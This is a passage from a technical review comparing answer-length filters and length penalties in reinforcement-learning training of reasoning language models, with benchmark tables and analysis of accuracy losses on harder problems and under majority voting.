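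BPPO finished a pass through the MATH problems 6.08 times as fast as GRPO. Most of that speed-up comes from packing pairs from many problems into each update, which cuts the number of updates to about an eighth. With the same number of updates as GRPO, BPPO was only 1.51 times as fast, because the model still had to generate every answer. Even then, its output was 40 per cent shorter than GRPO's, so the smaller number of updates does not explain the shorter answers.

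Fewer steps can reduce accuracy, though. With 32 answers sampled per problem, BPPO scored 3.1 points below GRPO on GSM8K, but half a point above it when both took the same number of steps.

### Why keeping short wrong answers can still shorten output

BPPO's success is surprising because it penalises short wrong answers and ignores long wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts that outputs shrink when accuracy is high and grow when it is low, because per-answer averaging favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. But BPPO shortened answers more on MATH, where the model was right less than half the time, than on GSM8K.

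Zhao and colleagues also trained on other pairs from GSM8K, without prefixes. The last column gives the push on average length that the idealised update predicts for the same choice in the eight-answer example:

| Right answer kept | Wrong answer kept | Accuracy (%) | Mean length | Push in the eight-answer example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 76.8 | 248 | – |
| Shortest | Shortest | 76.6 | 159 | −0.5 |
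| Longest | Longest | 75.5 | 297 | −2.0 |
| Longest | Shortest | 74.5 | 493 | +3.5 |
| Shortest | Longest | 39.8 | 117 | −6.0 |

The idealised update correctly predicts which pairs give the longest and shortest outputs. For the pairs in between, it wrongly predicts that keeping the longest correct and longest wrong answers shortens outputs more than keeping the shortest of each.

The length of the correct answer affected output length more than the length of the wrong one. Keeping the shortest correct answer instead of the longest cut the output by 334 tokens when the wrong answer was the shortest, and by 180 when it was the longest. Keeping the longest wrong answer instead of the shortest cut it by 196 tokens when the correct answer was the longest, but by only 42 when it was the shortest. BPPO can therefore shorten the output without keeping long wrong answers, as long as it reinforces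 very short correct ones.

A plausible reason is that reinforcing an answer steers the model more precisely than penalising one. Reinforcing a short correct answer makes that way of writing more likely, whereas penalising a short wrong answer shifts probability from it to many alternatives, some of which are also short. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The averaging method may also contribute. QLPO averages per token, so in the eight-answer example the wrong answers, which average 15,000 tokens, get three times the weight of the right ones, which average 5,000. BPPO's published formula uses the same number of tokens from each answer, so long wrong answers would get no extra weight.

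Accuracy collapsed to 39.8 per cent when a short correct answer was paired with a long wrong one, which also shows the danger in the idea behind QLPO and RoRecomp. Length alone is nearly enough to tell the right answer from the wrong one in such a pair, so the model can learn to be brief without learning to be correct. Zhao and colleagues argue that penalising short wrong answers prevents this. QLPO usually keeps a short wrong answer on problems that the model mostly fails, and RoRecomp returns its shortest wrong answers in the compensation batches. This may be why both methods avoid the collapse.

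### What the prefixes contribute

Early tokens can carry much of the information about whether an answer will succeed. *Re²* (2026) cut wrong answers off partway and had models continue from there. For most of the answers, continuing from the first 20 per cent was enough to lower accuracy significantly. An update limited to the beginning of a wrong answer can therefore still discourage the choice that led to the error.

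In BPPO, training on prefixes up to half the average answer length gave nearly the same accuracy as training on whole answers, while much shorter prefixes did worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that leaving out the endings avoids reinforcing needless checks. Using prefixes of the shortest pair instead of the whole answers had a modest effect on length. It cut output by a further 2 to 12 percentage points in the six main comparisons, but also lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points each time. The selected answers are already short, so half the average length probably covers most of each one.

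### Comparing results between groups

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from mathematics, where a program can reliably mark answers right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues point out that tasks scored by partial credit or human preferences would need a different way of forming pairs. The answers in their text experiments were only a few hundred tokens long, so the results are weak evidence about models that write 10,000 tokens.

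Each team ran its own baselines and had little reason to tune a competitor's method carefully. Chen and colleagues used GFPO as a baseline. Zhao and colleagues used CPPO, and its outputs were 1 to 34 per cent longer than GRPO's with groups of eight or 16. Nohara and colleagues ran a rare outside test of GFPO, but no independent group appears to have repeated the QLPO, RoRecomp or BPPO experiments.

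Even results from the same starting model are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 9,223 tokens on AIME 2024 after QLPO and 3,591 after RoRecomp, with accuracies of 57.9 and 50.0 per cent. But GRPO alone produced 12,237 tokens in Chen and colleagues' run and 6,241 in Li and colleagues', which had the tighter length cap. Before either team trained the model, Chen's team scored it at 56.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 54.6 per cent on OlympiadBench, while Li's team scored it at 52.7 and 60.0 per cent. These differences are larger than almost any change in accuracy that either team attributes to its filter.

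## Filtering compared with a length penalty

A developer who wants shorter answers can also keep every sampled answer in the update and lower the reward for long ones. This length penalty needs no extra sampling, so filtering needs some other advantage to justify its use. Its advocates argue that it leaves the reward for correctness unchanged. In practice, the two methods often push a model in nearly the same direction, and one form of penalty is equivalent to a filter when training does not compare answers with each other.

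### The main penalties

Arora and Zanette's penalty, which Nohara and colleagues call RLOO-LP, applies only to right answers and compares each one's length with that of the other right answers to the same problem:

$$R_i=c_i\left(1-\alpha\,\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{L_i-\mu_L}{s_L}\right)\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, $L_i$ is the answer's length, and $\mu_L$ and $s_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths. The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a correct answer of average length loses α/2, and no correct answer loses more than α.

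The adaptive penalty ALP charges for every token, and charges more on problems that the model often solves:

$$R_i=c_i-\beta L_i\max\!\left(p,\tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

where *p* is the share of the group's answers that are right. With eight answers per problem, a token costs eight times as much on a problem the model always solves as on one it never solves. Wrong answers pay as well.

A hard token limit τ is simpler. An answer scores 1 if it is right and no longer than τ, and 0 otherwise. ThinkPrune trains with such a limit and tightens it in stages. Generation can stop at the limit, which saves computation, but a correct answer that needs one more token scores 0, the same as a wrong one.

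Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, keep length out of the comparison between right and wrong answers. Their method, Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization, raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones, and gives each right answer the weight

$$\omega_i=\frac{e^{(1-L_i/C)/\lambda}}{\operatorname{mean}_{\,j\ \text{right}}\,e^{(1-L_j/C)/\lambda}}$$

where *C* is the maximum length and a smaller λ favours short answers more strongly. The weight is always positive. If *C* is 8,000 tokens, a right answer of 2,000 tokens counts 1.6 times as much as one of 4,000 when λ is 0.5, and 12 times as much when λ is 0.1. At the stronger setting, DRPO comes close to discarding the longer answer.

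### Where a penalty becomes a filter

In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with GRPO under a hard token limit and removed the KL penalty and the group normalisation. The reward itself then serves as the advantage, so the model is trained to imitate those of its own answers that are both correct and short.

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, this cut mean answer length over five mathematics benchmarks from 10,178 to 2,186 tokens, while accuracy rose from 59.0 to 59.9 per cent. On the 7-billion-parameter version, length fell from 8,199 to 2,454 tokens and accuracy from 73.3 to 72.8 per cent.

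The methods differ once training compares answers with each other. Suppose a model writes three answers to a problem. The penalty takes 0.1 per thousand tokens from right answers, and the filter keeps the shortest two:

| Answer | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, penalty | Advantage, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.71 | +1.27 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −1.41 | −1.18 | −1.00 |
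| Right, 6,000 tokens | +0.71 | −0.09 | 0 |

Both methods shift reinforcement from the long correct answer to the short one, with almost the same update. But if only the 6,000-token answer is correct, the filter keeps only the two wrong answers, and the model learns nothing from them. The penalty still gives the correct answer an advantage of +1.41, because only that answer has a positive reward.

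### The case for filtering

One argument for filtering is that a penalty needs a carefully tuned coefficient. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, gave short right answers a reward of 1 and varied the reward for long right ones. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model:

| Reward for a long right answer | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Mean length | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Mean length |
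|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 12,019 | 81.0 | 4,636 |
| 0.7 | 35.8 | 7,557 | 84.8 | 2,343 |
| 0.5 | 28.8 | 5,350 | 82.2 | 1,417 |
| 0.3 | 16.9 | 2,781 | 70.4 | 651 |
| 0 | 7.9 | 1,510 | 43.6 | 314 |

A poorly chosen length penalty can ruin the model. The seven shortest-k filters on Phi-4-reasoning look much safer, since all kept average accuracy close to GRPO's. But they shortened answers by at most 15 per cent, and a penalty that shortened them as little might be equally harmless. A filter also has settings to choose, including the group size, the number of answers retained and the ranking rule.

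The size of a penalty's coefficient can also be a poor guide to the penalty's effect. *LEAD* (2026) calls the ratio of the correctness and length weights the control on length pressure, and argues that GRPO causes trouble by adding the two rewards before normalising them. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, a small length weight has a small effect. When every answer is right, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient. A penalty of 0.001 per thousand tokens then gives the same advantages as one of 0.1.

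A penalty can also make a correct answer's advantage negative, as in the table of three answers above. Li and colleagues consider this the root cause of lost accuracy, and Chen and colleagues make the same objection in support of QLPO. Li's team gives an example with three wrong answers and three correct ones that are 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens long. RLOO-LP lowers the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, and the advantage of the longest one falls from +1 to −0.17.

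Those rewards correspond to α = 1, but the DRPO experiments used RLOO-LP with α between 0.05 and 0.2. At 0.2, the rewards would be about 0.95, 0.92 and 0.84, and the longest right answer would have an advantage of +0.86. A right answer can then fall below the group's average only if more than 80 per cent of the group is right. The model has little left to learn about correctness on such problems, so the developer may want to discourage the longest answers to them.

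The same is true of ALP in those experiments. Its largest coefficient was 0.0000001 per token, so an answer at the 8,000-token limit lost at most 0.0008 of reward, too little to turn a right answer's advantage negative in a mixed group of eight. The penalty would have acted almost entirely through groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, where normalisation magnifies it. Strong penalties do risk the sign change, but it probably doesn't explain most of the accuracy these two baselines lost.

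The third argument comes from early runs by Shrivastava and colleagues, who mention that scaling up the length penalty in their reward either did little or reduced accuracy. They give no figures. For correct answers, the penalty applies only above 25,600 tokens. Answers in the GRPO run averaged 14,000 tokens at the end, so a stronger penalty would still not have affected most of them. Shrivastava and colleagues also kept the penalty in every run that used filtering.

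A filter also discards information that a penalty would use. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a filter that drops an answer if it is above average on one reward and below average on another. The task was calling software tools, with rewards for correctness and length. Of the dropped answers, 23 per cent matched the reference solution exactly, and this rose to 27 per cent when a third reward, for format, was added. Enlarging the group from four answers to 64 reversed the filter's decision on 16 per cent of the answers with two rewards and 27 per cent with three. These percentages do not carry over to a shortest-k filter, which does not select by conflict between rewards, but a shortest-k filter can also reject a correct answer because of the other answers in its group.

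### Penalties with repaired training

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that penalties lose accuracy because of faults in the training method. They used the hard token limit, set at 4,000 tokens, and sampled 16 answers per problem from the distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Their recipe, Doing Length Penalty Right (DLER), makes three changes to GRPO:

- It subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch. On AIME 2024 this gave about three points more accuracy than GRPO at the same length.
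- It widens the upper clipping margin. The tokens that clipping removed were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning.
- It uses dynamic sampling. At the start, about half the problems had no rewarded answer, mostly because all 16 ran past the limit. Later, nearly 40 per cent of the batch consisted of problems with 16 rewarded answers, and the model settled at about 2,000 tokens even though the limit allowed twice that.

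Mean length across five benchmarks fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and mean accuracy rose from 68.0 to 69.7 per cent. The team also retrained with other penalties under the same recipe. Each gave a different balance of length and accuracy, but none clearly improved on the plain limit, which supports the team's view that the optimiser matters more than the shape of the penalty.

The recipe did reduce the accuracy of a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 66.4 to 63.5 per cent as mean length dropped from 5,996 to 2,735 tokens. Liu and colleagues suspected that public training problems were too easy for the model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model, which raised the mean length to 3,237 tokens.

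In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked to the reward for the cause of collapse, in which answers become very short and accuracy falls sharply. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps under 11 reward configurations. All eight configurations that applied a continuous length penalty to wrong answers collapsed. In three of those runs, right answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and the length penalty on wrong answers had a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. MATH-500 accuracy in these three runs fell from 88.8 per cent before training to between 62 and 66 per cent.

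With no length term for wrong answers, one run stayed at 84.4 per cent and another fell to 59.6 per cent. If a brevity bonus caused collapse half the time regardless of how wrong answers were treated, three collapses in a row would still happen one time in eight. The eight failures out of eight are stronger evidence, although they all come from one small model.

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to groups in which every answer is wrong. They argue that as lengths become similar, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow without bound. In fact, no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.9 in size, but a difference of a few tokens can count as much as one of several thousand. Yu had stopped a similar collapse by ignoring groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. The three runs with small weights are also puzzling, because their printed formula penalizes the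 shortest wrong answers most, whereas the explanation requires the longest to be penalized most.

Their remedy, the Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward (ACOER), gives a brevity bonus to right answers only:

$$R=1+\alpha_t\,\frac{\log\big(1+5(1-L/B_t)\big)}{\log 6}$$

The budget $B_t$ is 85 per cent of a running average of correct answers' lengths, so it falls as those answers get shorter, down to a set minimum. The weight $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02 and grows by 2 per cent per update, but shrinks by 5 per cent if recent accuracy has dropped by two points or more. The formula is undefined for answers much longer than the budget, so the program presumably sets a floor.

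Training with ACOER shortened MATH-500 answers from 5,553 to 2,134 tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.8 to 88.4 per cent. GRPO without a length reward shortened them to 4,091 tokens, so ACOER's own contribution is the further cut of about 48 per cent. On level 5 problems, the hardest, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent. One of the two runs with a fixed bonus also avoided collapse, so a single stable run of ACOER would not show that its adaptive parts prevent it.

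*ERR+* (2026) reduces the reward for a wrong answer if it is longer than the group's average and adds nothing if it is shorter. This removes the bonus for giving up early, but when every answer in a group is wrong, the shorter ones still receive higher rewards than the longer ones. By Lee and colleagues' argument, the method should therefore be prone to the same collapse.

### Cutting outliers and tightening targets

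Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT) penalises only extreme lengths. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed that answers grew longer during training even on problems the model already solved every time, although groups of all-correct answers contribute nothing to GRPO's update. They attribute this growth to habits learned on hard problems, such as writing "wait" and "however" more often.

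DOT acts only when every answer in a group is right. It cuts off any answer that runs at least 32 tokens past the group's mean length plus three standard deviations, then rescores it. A cut answer usually loses its conclusion and scores 0. If this happens to one answer in a group of 32, that answer gets an advantage of −5.57 and each of the others gets +0.18. The method selects answers by length and correctness, as a filter does, but penalizes the ones it selects. It affects about 0.5 per cent of answers. It needs large groups, because in a group of eight no answer can be more than 2.65 standard deviations above the mean length.

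The runs also capped all answers during training at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, with these results on AIME 2024:

| Distilled model | Accuracy before (%) | Length before | Accuracy, 4,000 cap (%) | Length, 4,000 cap | Accuracy, 8,000 cap (%) | Length, 8,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.0 | 15,498 | 43.1 | 3,342 | 52.2 | 5,151 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 13,088 | 54.8 | 2,958 | 62.6 | 4,903 |
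| 32 billion | 72.4 | 10,299 | 65.3 | 2,622 | 73.2 | 4,151 |

The cap is itself a hard token limit, so the shorter answers can't be attributed to DOT alone. The tighter cap also lowered the largest model's score by seven points.

ExpThink gives each problem a target length based on the shortest correct answer the model has produced for it so far in training. A correct answer within 10 per cent of that length earns the full reward, and a longer correct answer earns half. The target can only fall, whereas a shortest-k filter's cutoff rises if the model's answers get longer.

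Bian and colleagues also divide advantages by the number of correct answers instead of the standard deviation, which makes updates larger on hard problems. Answers became 66 per cent shorter on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 77 per cent shorter on Qwen3-8B, and average accuracy rose on both. A lucky short guess could set a target that the model can never meet by sound reasoning. Before ExpThink, HAPO had already used the shortest past correct answer as a target, but Bian and colleagues did not include it among their baselines.

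### How good the comparisons are

The fairest comparisons train every method on the same model and problems. In the DRPO experiments, Li's team retrained three penalties alongside their own method, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 8,000 tokens. The table shows each method at its best balance of accuracy and length, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B (%) | Length, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B (%) | Length, 7B |
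|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO-LP | 56.7 | 2,531 | 69.2 | 2,649 |
| ALP | 60.6 | 3,494 | 67.9 | 2,170 |
| HAPO | 53.4 | 1,791 | 59.6 | 1,717 |
| DRPO | 62.4 | 1,527 | 71.4 | 1,502 |

DRPO has a clear lead, but part of it may come from its training objective, which differs from GRPO's. Nohara and colleagues retrained RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO in the same set-up and found broadly similar relationships between length and accuracy.

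Their study also provides the most direct comparison of a shortest-k filter with penalties. On the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalties and DRPO shortened answers, but they could not reproduce the shortening reported for GFPO, the filter. This result favours penalties, although it covers only one filter setting on a small model. The Phi-4 experiment provides no comparable evidence for the filter.

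Comparisons with published checkpoints are weaker evidence, because the models differ in training data, length limits and computation as well as in method. Chen and colleagues compare QLPO with ThinkPrune and other penalties this way, and the main tables for DLER and ExpThink also use such comparisons. DOT's table combines Wu and colleagues' own tests of some checkpoints with figures from other papers.

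Even the same checkpoint can score differently when different groups test it. Liu and colleagues measured their 7-billion-parameter DLER model at 55.6 per cent on AIME 2024, slightly above the original model's 55.4. Wu and colleagues measured it at 50.6 per cent and the original at 55.1. They found similar answer lengths to Liu and colleagues, so they reproduced the shortening on this benchmark, but they did not reproduce the finding that accuracy was preserved.

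### Filters and penalties together

Several experiments have combined the two approaches without separating their effects. The GFPO runs on Phi-4-reasoning did this, and DLER combines a token limit with dynamic sampling, which filters whole problems. Xu and colleagues filtered individual answers and added a length reward, but that reward favoured longer thinking, so their results provide little evidence about shortening.

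The RoRecomp experiments come closer to a proper test. On the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding selection of short correct and long incorrect answers to a hard length cap halved answer length compared with the cap alone and lowered accuracy by about one point. A run with the filter but no cap would show whether the cap still has any effect when the filter is used.

A length penalty could also help a shortest-k filter when all the kept answers are correct, because even a small penalty would rank them by length. But GRPO's normalisation would turn the small differences in reward into full-sized advantages, so a developer would need to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as DLER does, to keep the added pressure towards short answers mild.

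## When shorter reasoning loses accuracy

Papers on shorter reasoning often report that accuracy did not fall, but they use different standards for this claim. The weakest standard is a statistical test that finds no significant difference, which means only that chance could explain the gap. If the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from −8 to +4 points, the change is not significant, but accuracy could still have fallen by eight points.

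To show that a difference in accuracy is small, a researcher chooses a margin, such as one point, and calculates a 90 per cent interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −1 and +1, the two models are *equivalent* within one point. This is the same as passing two tests at the 5 per cent level, one ruling out a larger loss and the other a larger gain.

A method that shortens answers can also lose accuracy and still be more accurate than other methods at the same length. *Length Value Model* (2026) gives an example from AIME 2025, where a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 60.0 per cent with 6,595 tokens per answer. A version trained with a length penalty scored 51.3 per cent with 5,599 tokens. Steering the original model towards shorter text as it wrote gave 54.2 per cent with 5,611 tokens. Steering therefore scored higher than the length penalty at almost the same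 length, though by only three points on 30 problems, and almost six points lower than the original model without steering.

### What the GFPO scores can support

Shrivastava and colleagues used the weakest standard. They found no significant difference in accuracy between GRPO and any of their nine filters, but the scores have a pattern:

| Benchmark | Gain from GRPO (points) | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, nine filters (%) | Filters below GRPO |
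|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | +8.2 | 72.4 | 68.5 to 70.8 | 9 |
| AIME 2024 | +5.5 | 77.7 | 75.1 to 79.6 | 7 |
| Omni-MATH | +1.3 | 86.0 | 87.4 to 89.3 | 0 |
| GPQA | +0.5 | 67.5 | 68.1 to 70.8 | 0 |
| LiveCodeBench | −1.0 | 56.7 | 56.4 to 59.8 | 2 |

All nine filters scored below GRPO on AIME 2025, but this is weak evidence that filtering lowers accuracy, because the nine comparisons share one GRPO run and the same 30 problems. If filtering made no difference, the ten models' scores would be ten draws from the same distribution, and GRPO would score highest one time in ten, not one time in 512 as it would if the comparisons were independent coin tosses. GRPO's last place on Omni-MATH and GPQA is equally weak evidence that filtering raises accuracy.

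The filters fell behind GRPO mainly on the two benchmarks where GRPO had helped most. Shortening the reasoning may have undone some of that gain. A lucky GRPO run would produce the same pattern, though, because it would inflate both GRPO's gain and the filters' shortfall. Repeating the GRPO run with several seeds would help separate the two explanations.

Thirty problems are also too few to show equivalence. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) compared a model with a version trained to write less, using 279 competition problems and one answer to each. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −3.6 to +5.7 points, too wide to establish equivalence even within three points. With that much variation, showing equivalence within two points would take about 1,100 problems. Shrivastava and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem, which removes only part of this noise.

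### Losses on the harder problems

Shrivastava and colleagues divided the AIME 2025 problems into four levels, according to how often the model had solved them before reinforcement learning. Every method scored 98 or 99 per cent on the easy problems. On medium ones, the adaptive filter, which keeps more answers when a problem looks hard, scored 90.2 per cent against GRPO's 88.4. Averaging their published breakdown gives these accuracies for the other two levels:

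| Method | Hard (%) | Very hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.3 | 15.2 |
| GRPO | 73.4 | 26.6 |
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 69.8 | 23.0 |
| Shortest 8 of 24 | 73.4 | 22.7 |
| Token efficiency | 67.7 | 22.3 |
| Adaptive | 64.1 | 27.0 |

None of these filters matched GRPO at both levels. The adaptive filter's drop on hard problems was 9.4 points, more than half of what GRPO had gained there, though Shrivastava and colleagues call it modest. The percentages imply that the hard level contains six problems and the very hard level eight. The drop on hard problems is therefore 18 answers out of 192, and one or two problems could account for it.

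Their explanation is that discarding long answers is safe for easy problems, which don't need them, and for very hard problems, which long answers rarely solve, whereas hard problems sometimes need the extra length. The results on very hard problems fit this explanation poorly, since three of the four filters lowered accuracy on them by 3.5 to 4.3 points.

Shrivastava and colleagues also sorted each model's answers at each difficulty level into quarters by length. On hard problems, the two shorter quarters of the GRPO-trained model's answers averaged 12,700 and 16,300 tokens, with accuracies of 83 and 85 per cent. The two longer quarters averaged 19,800 and 23,800 tokens, with accuracies of 65 and 60 per cent. The researchers concluded that the best length for hard problems is about 12,000 to 16,000 tokens.

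That range fits GRPO and three of the filters. The token-efficiency model did best in the shortest quarter of its answers, at 8,900 tokens, so the best length seems to depend on the model as well as the problem. Sorting by level also doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty, because the longest quarter probably contains more answers to the hardest of the six problems.

GFPO reduced the share of answers above 20,000 tokens from 32 to about 22 per cent. Shrivastava and colleagues also report that GFPO's longest answers to hard problems were more accurate than GRPO's, at 66.7 against 52.1 per cent. In their appendix, however, GRPO's accuracy is 60.4 per cent, and 52.1 per cent is the figure for the GFPO filter that kept eight of 16 answers. According to the appendix, only one of the four filters was more accurate than GRPO in the longest quarter of answers to hard problems, and two were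 for very hard problems.

### Accuracy often peaks at a middle length

To see how accuracy changes with length, Nohara and colleagues trained many models, varying the strength of each length control and keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. They varied RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only ALP on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Each of these three models also had a baseline without a length penalty. They left out GFPO because it had failed to shorten answers in their trials.

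In most cases accuracy rose with average length, reached a peak, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version with a penalty scored 24.7 per cent at about 6,600 tokens and the version without one scored 19.5 per cent at more than 12,000. The distilled model showed the same pattern on all four mathematics benchmarks, and on programming problems after separate training on code.

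Shorter answers gave the distilled model fewer tokens to learn from, but this does not fully explain why strong penalties hurt it. When Nohara and colleagues compared the runs after equal training time, which gave the runs with short answers more steps, the heavily penalised models still did worse. The 32,000-token limit does not explain why long answers failed either, since doubling it left the curve much the same.

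On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, both Qwen3 models' accuracy kept rising with reasoning length, up to the greatest length tested. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 27.4 to 35.6 per cent and Qwen3-4B-Base from 13.3 to 21.5 per cent. On the other benchmarks, accuracy peaked mildly among the length-penalised versions of Qwen3-1.7B, but the unpenalised version matched or slightly beat that peak.

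The height of a peak is partly luck, since it is the best of several noisy scores. Chance is less likely to explain the overall shape, which recurred with three different length controls. The curve suggests why studies disagree about how shortening affects accuracy. Shortening can raise accuracy if a model writes more than its best length, but below that length every cut lowers it. On the hardest problems, the best length may be greater than anything the model has yet produced, which would fit the filters' lower scores on AIME 2025.

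### The most common answer and the single answer

Longer reasoning also had an effect that ordinary accuracy scores don't show. For each problem, Nohara and colleagues grouped matching sampled answers. *Mode accuracy* is the share of problems for which the most common answer is right. *Mode leakage* is the average share of samples that give any other answer.

Suppose two models each answer three problems ten times:

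| Problem | Shorter model | Longer model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 right, 1 wrong | 7 right, 3 different wrong answers |
| B | 9 right, 1 wrong | 7 right, 3 different wrong answers |
| C | 2 right, 7 with the same wrong answer, 1 other | 4 right, 6 different wrong answers |
| Single-answer accuracy | 67% | 60% |
| Mode accuracy | 67% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 17% | 40% |

The model with shorter reasoning is better for a user who sees only one answer. But if a system samples many answers and returns the most common one, it should use the model with longer reasoning, because that model's wrong answers rarely match.

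Nohara and colleagues found this divergence in most of their settings. As answers grew longer, mode accuracy continued to rise after single-answer accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. Leakage rose too, meaning that individual answers differed from the most common answer more often. Leakage was also high at short lengths in several settings, but there no answer was clearly the most common and mode accuracy was low.

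A developer who judges a length filter by single answers could therefore weaken a voting system without noticing. The harm depends on the number of votes. In the example, with three votes and ties broken at random, the model with shorter answers scores 69 per cent and the one with longer answers scores 71. With many votes, the longer-answering model approaches 100 per cent while the other stays near 67. Nohara and colleagues did not compare the models at equal total compute, which would allow more votes from the model with shorter answers.

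Sampled answers can agree and still be wrong, as problem C shows for the shorter model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a finding by Ding that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 per cent of the difficult science questions where more than 80 per cent of its samples agreed. If shorter reasoning makes a model more consistent, the model may only be repeating the same wrong answers more often.

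### Choosing a short answer and training for short answers

Some of the strongest evidence for short reasoning comes from models whose training did not change. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 answers to each question and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. They left out answers that hit the token limit. Averages over three mathematics competitions were:

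| Model | Random: accuracy (%) | Random: tokens | Shortest: accuracy (%) | Shortest: tokens | Longest: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 47.7 | 12,270 | 63.4 | 7,083 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.5 | 11,218 | 60.0 | 5,791 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.9 | 14,685 | 71.1 | 10,109 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78.2 | 18,954 | 83.3 | 12,750 | 58.9 |

The shortest answer was more accurate than a random one in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, including those with a set of science questions. The largest exception was QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, where choosing the shortest answer lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 66.7 per cent.

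Lorup found a weaker tendency for shorter answers to be correct in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. When one of two answers to the same hard problem was right and the other wrong, the shorter one was right 60 per cent of the time. On an easier set of problems the figure was 54 per cent, with an interval that included 50 per cent.

Choosing the shortest of several answers takes more computation than sampling just one. With 20 samples, QwQ-32B writes about 200,000 tokens instead of 14,700, even if all the samples stop when the first one finishes. The method does reduce waiting time, and it uses less computation than ordinary voting. Hassid and colleagues extended it into a voting method that stops all samples once the first few finish and votes among those. With three finished answers, it beat ordinary majority voting at every computing budget they tested and was up to 33 per cent faster.

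These gains may not carry over to a model trained to write less. Among several attempts at one problem, a short one often takes a direct route, so choosing it uses length as a clue to which attempt is better. Training for brevity changes all the attempts, including those that would have succeeded only after a long search. Hassid and colleagues found that models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of the questions as on the easiest third.

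They tested training separately. For 1,000 questions they sampled ten answers each from QwQ-32B, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the shortest, the longest or a random answer to each question:

| Training answers | Accuracy, 32B (%) | Tokens, 32B | Accuracy, 7B (%) | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.3 | 17,729 | 18.2 | 24,686 |
| Longest | 56.0 | 18,094 | 16.8 | 25,586 |
| Shortest | 57.9 | 16,706 | 18.0 | 23,256 |

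Training on the shortest answers cut length by 6 per cent in both models, compared with 31 to 48 per cent from choosing the shortest sample. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points in the larger model and did not improve in the smaller one. Both models learned by imitation, so these results are weak evidence about filters such as GFPO, which compare the kept answers with each other. *ChainPrune* (2026) also reports that training on shorter correct answers gave shorter outputs with equal accuracy.

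### A loss shown to be small

Lorup's study provides the strongest evidence that shorter reasoning can preserve accuracy. It fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B in two rounds on the model's own answers, keeping the two shortest correct answers of four for each problem, plus a small share that the model wrote after reading all four. On 8,983 problems kept out of training, the resulting model, Concise-9B, used 34 per cent fewer tokens than the original. Its accuracy was 82.0 per cent, against 82.2 for the original, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.77 to +0.36 points, so the two models were equivalent within one point. On a separate set of 498 problems, their majority votes over three or four answers were equivalent within two points.

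Both models had to answer after at most 32,000 thinking tokens. This limit held back the original model more, because that model reached it on 213 of the 1,276 hardest problems, compared with 93 for Concise-9B. When Lorup let those answers continue to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the hardest problems than the original model. Competition mathematics accounted for 15 of the 25, a loss of 5.4 points on that group. Over all 8,983 problems, the models were still equivalent within one point, so the average did not show the loss on the problems that most needed long reasoning.

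GFPO may cause a similar loss that the reported results don't show. Shrivastava and colleagues limited answers to about 31,000 tokens, and the longest quarter of GRPO's answers to very hard problems averaged 27,500, close to that limit. A higher limit might have helped GRPO more than the models trained on filtered answers.

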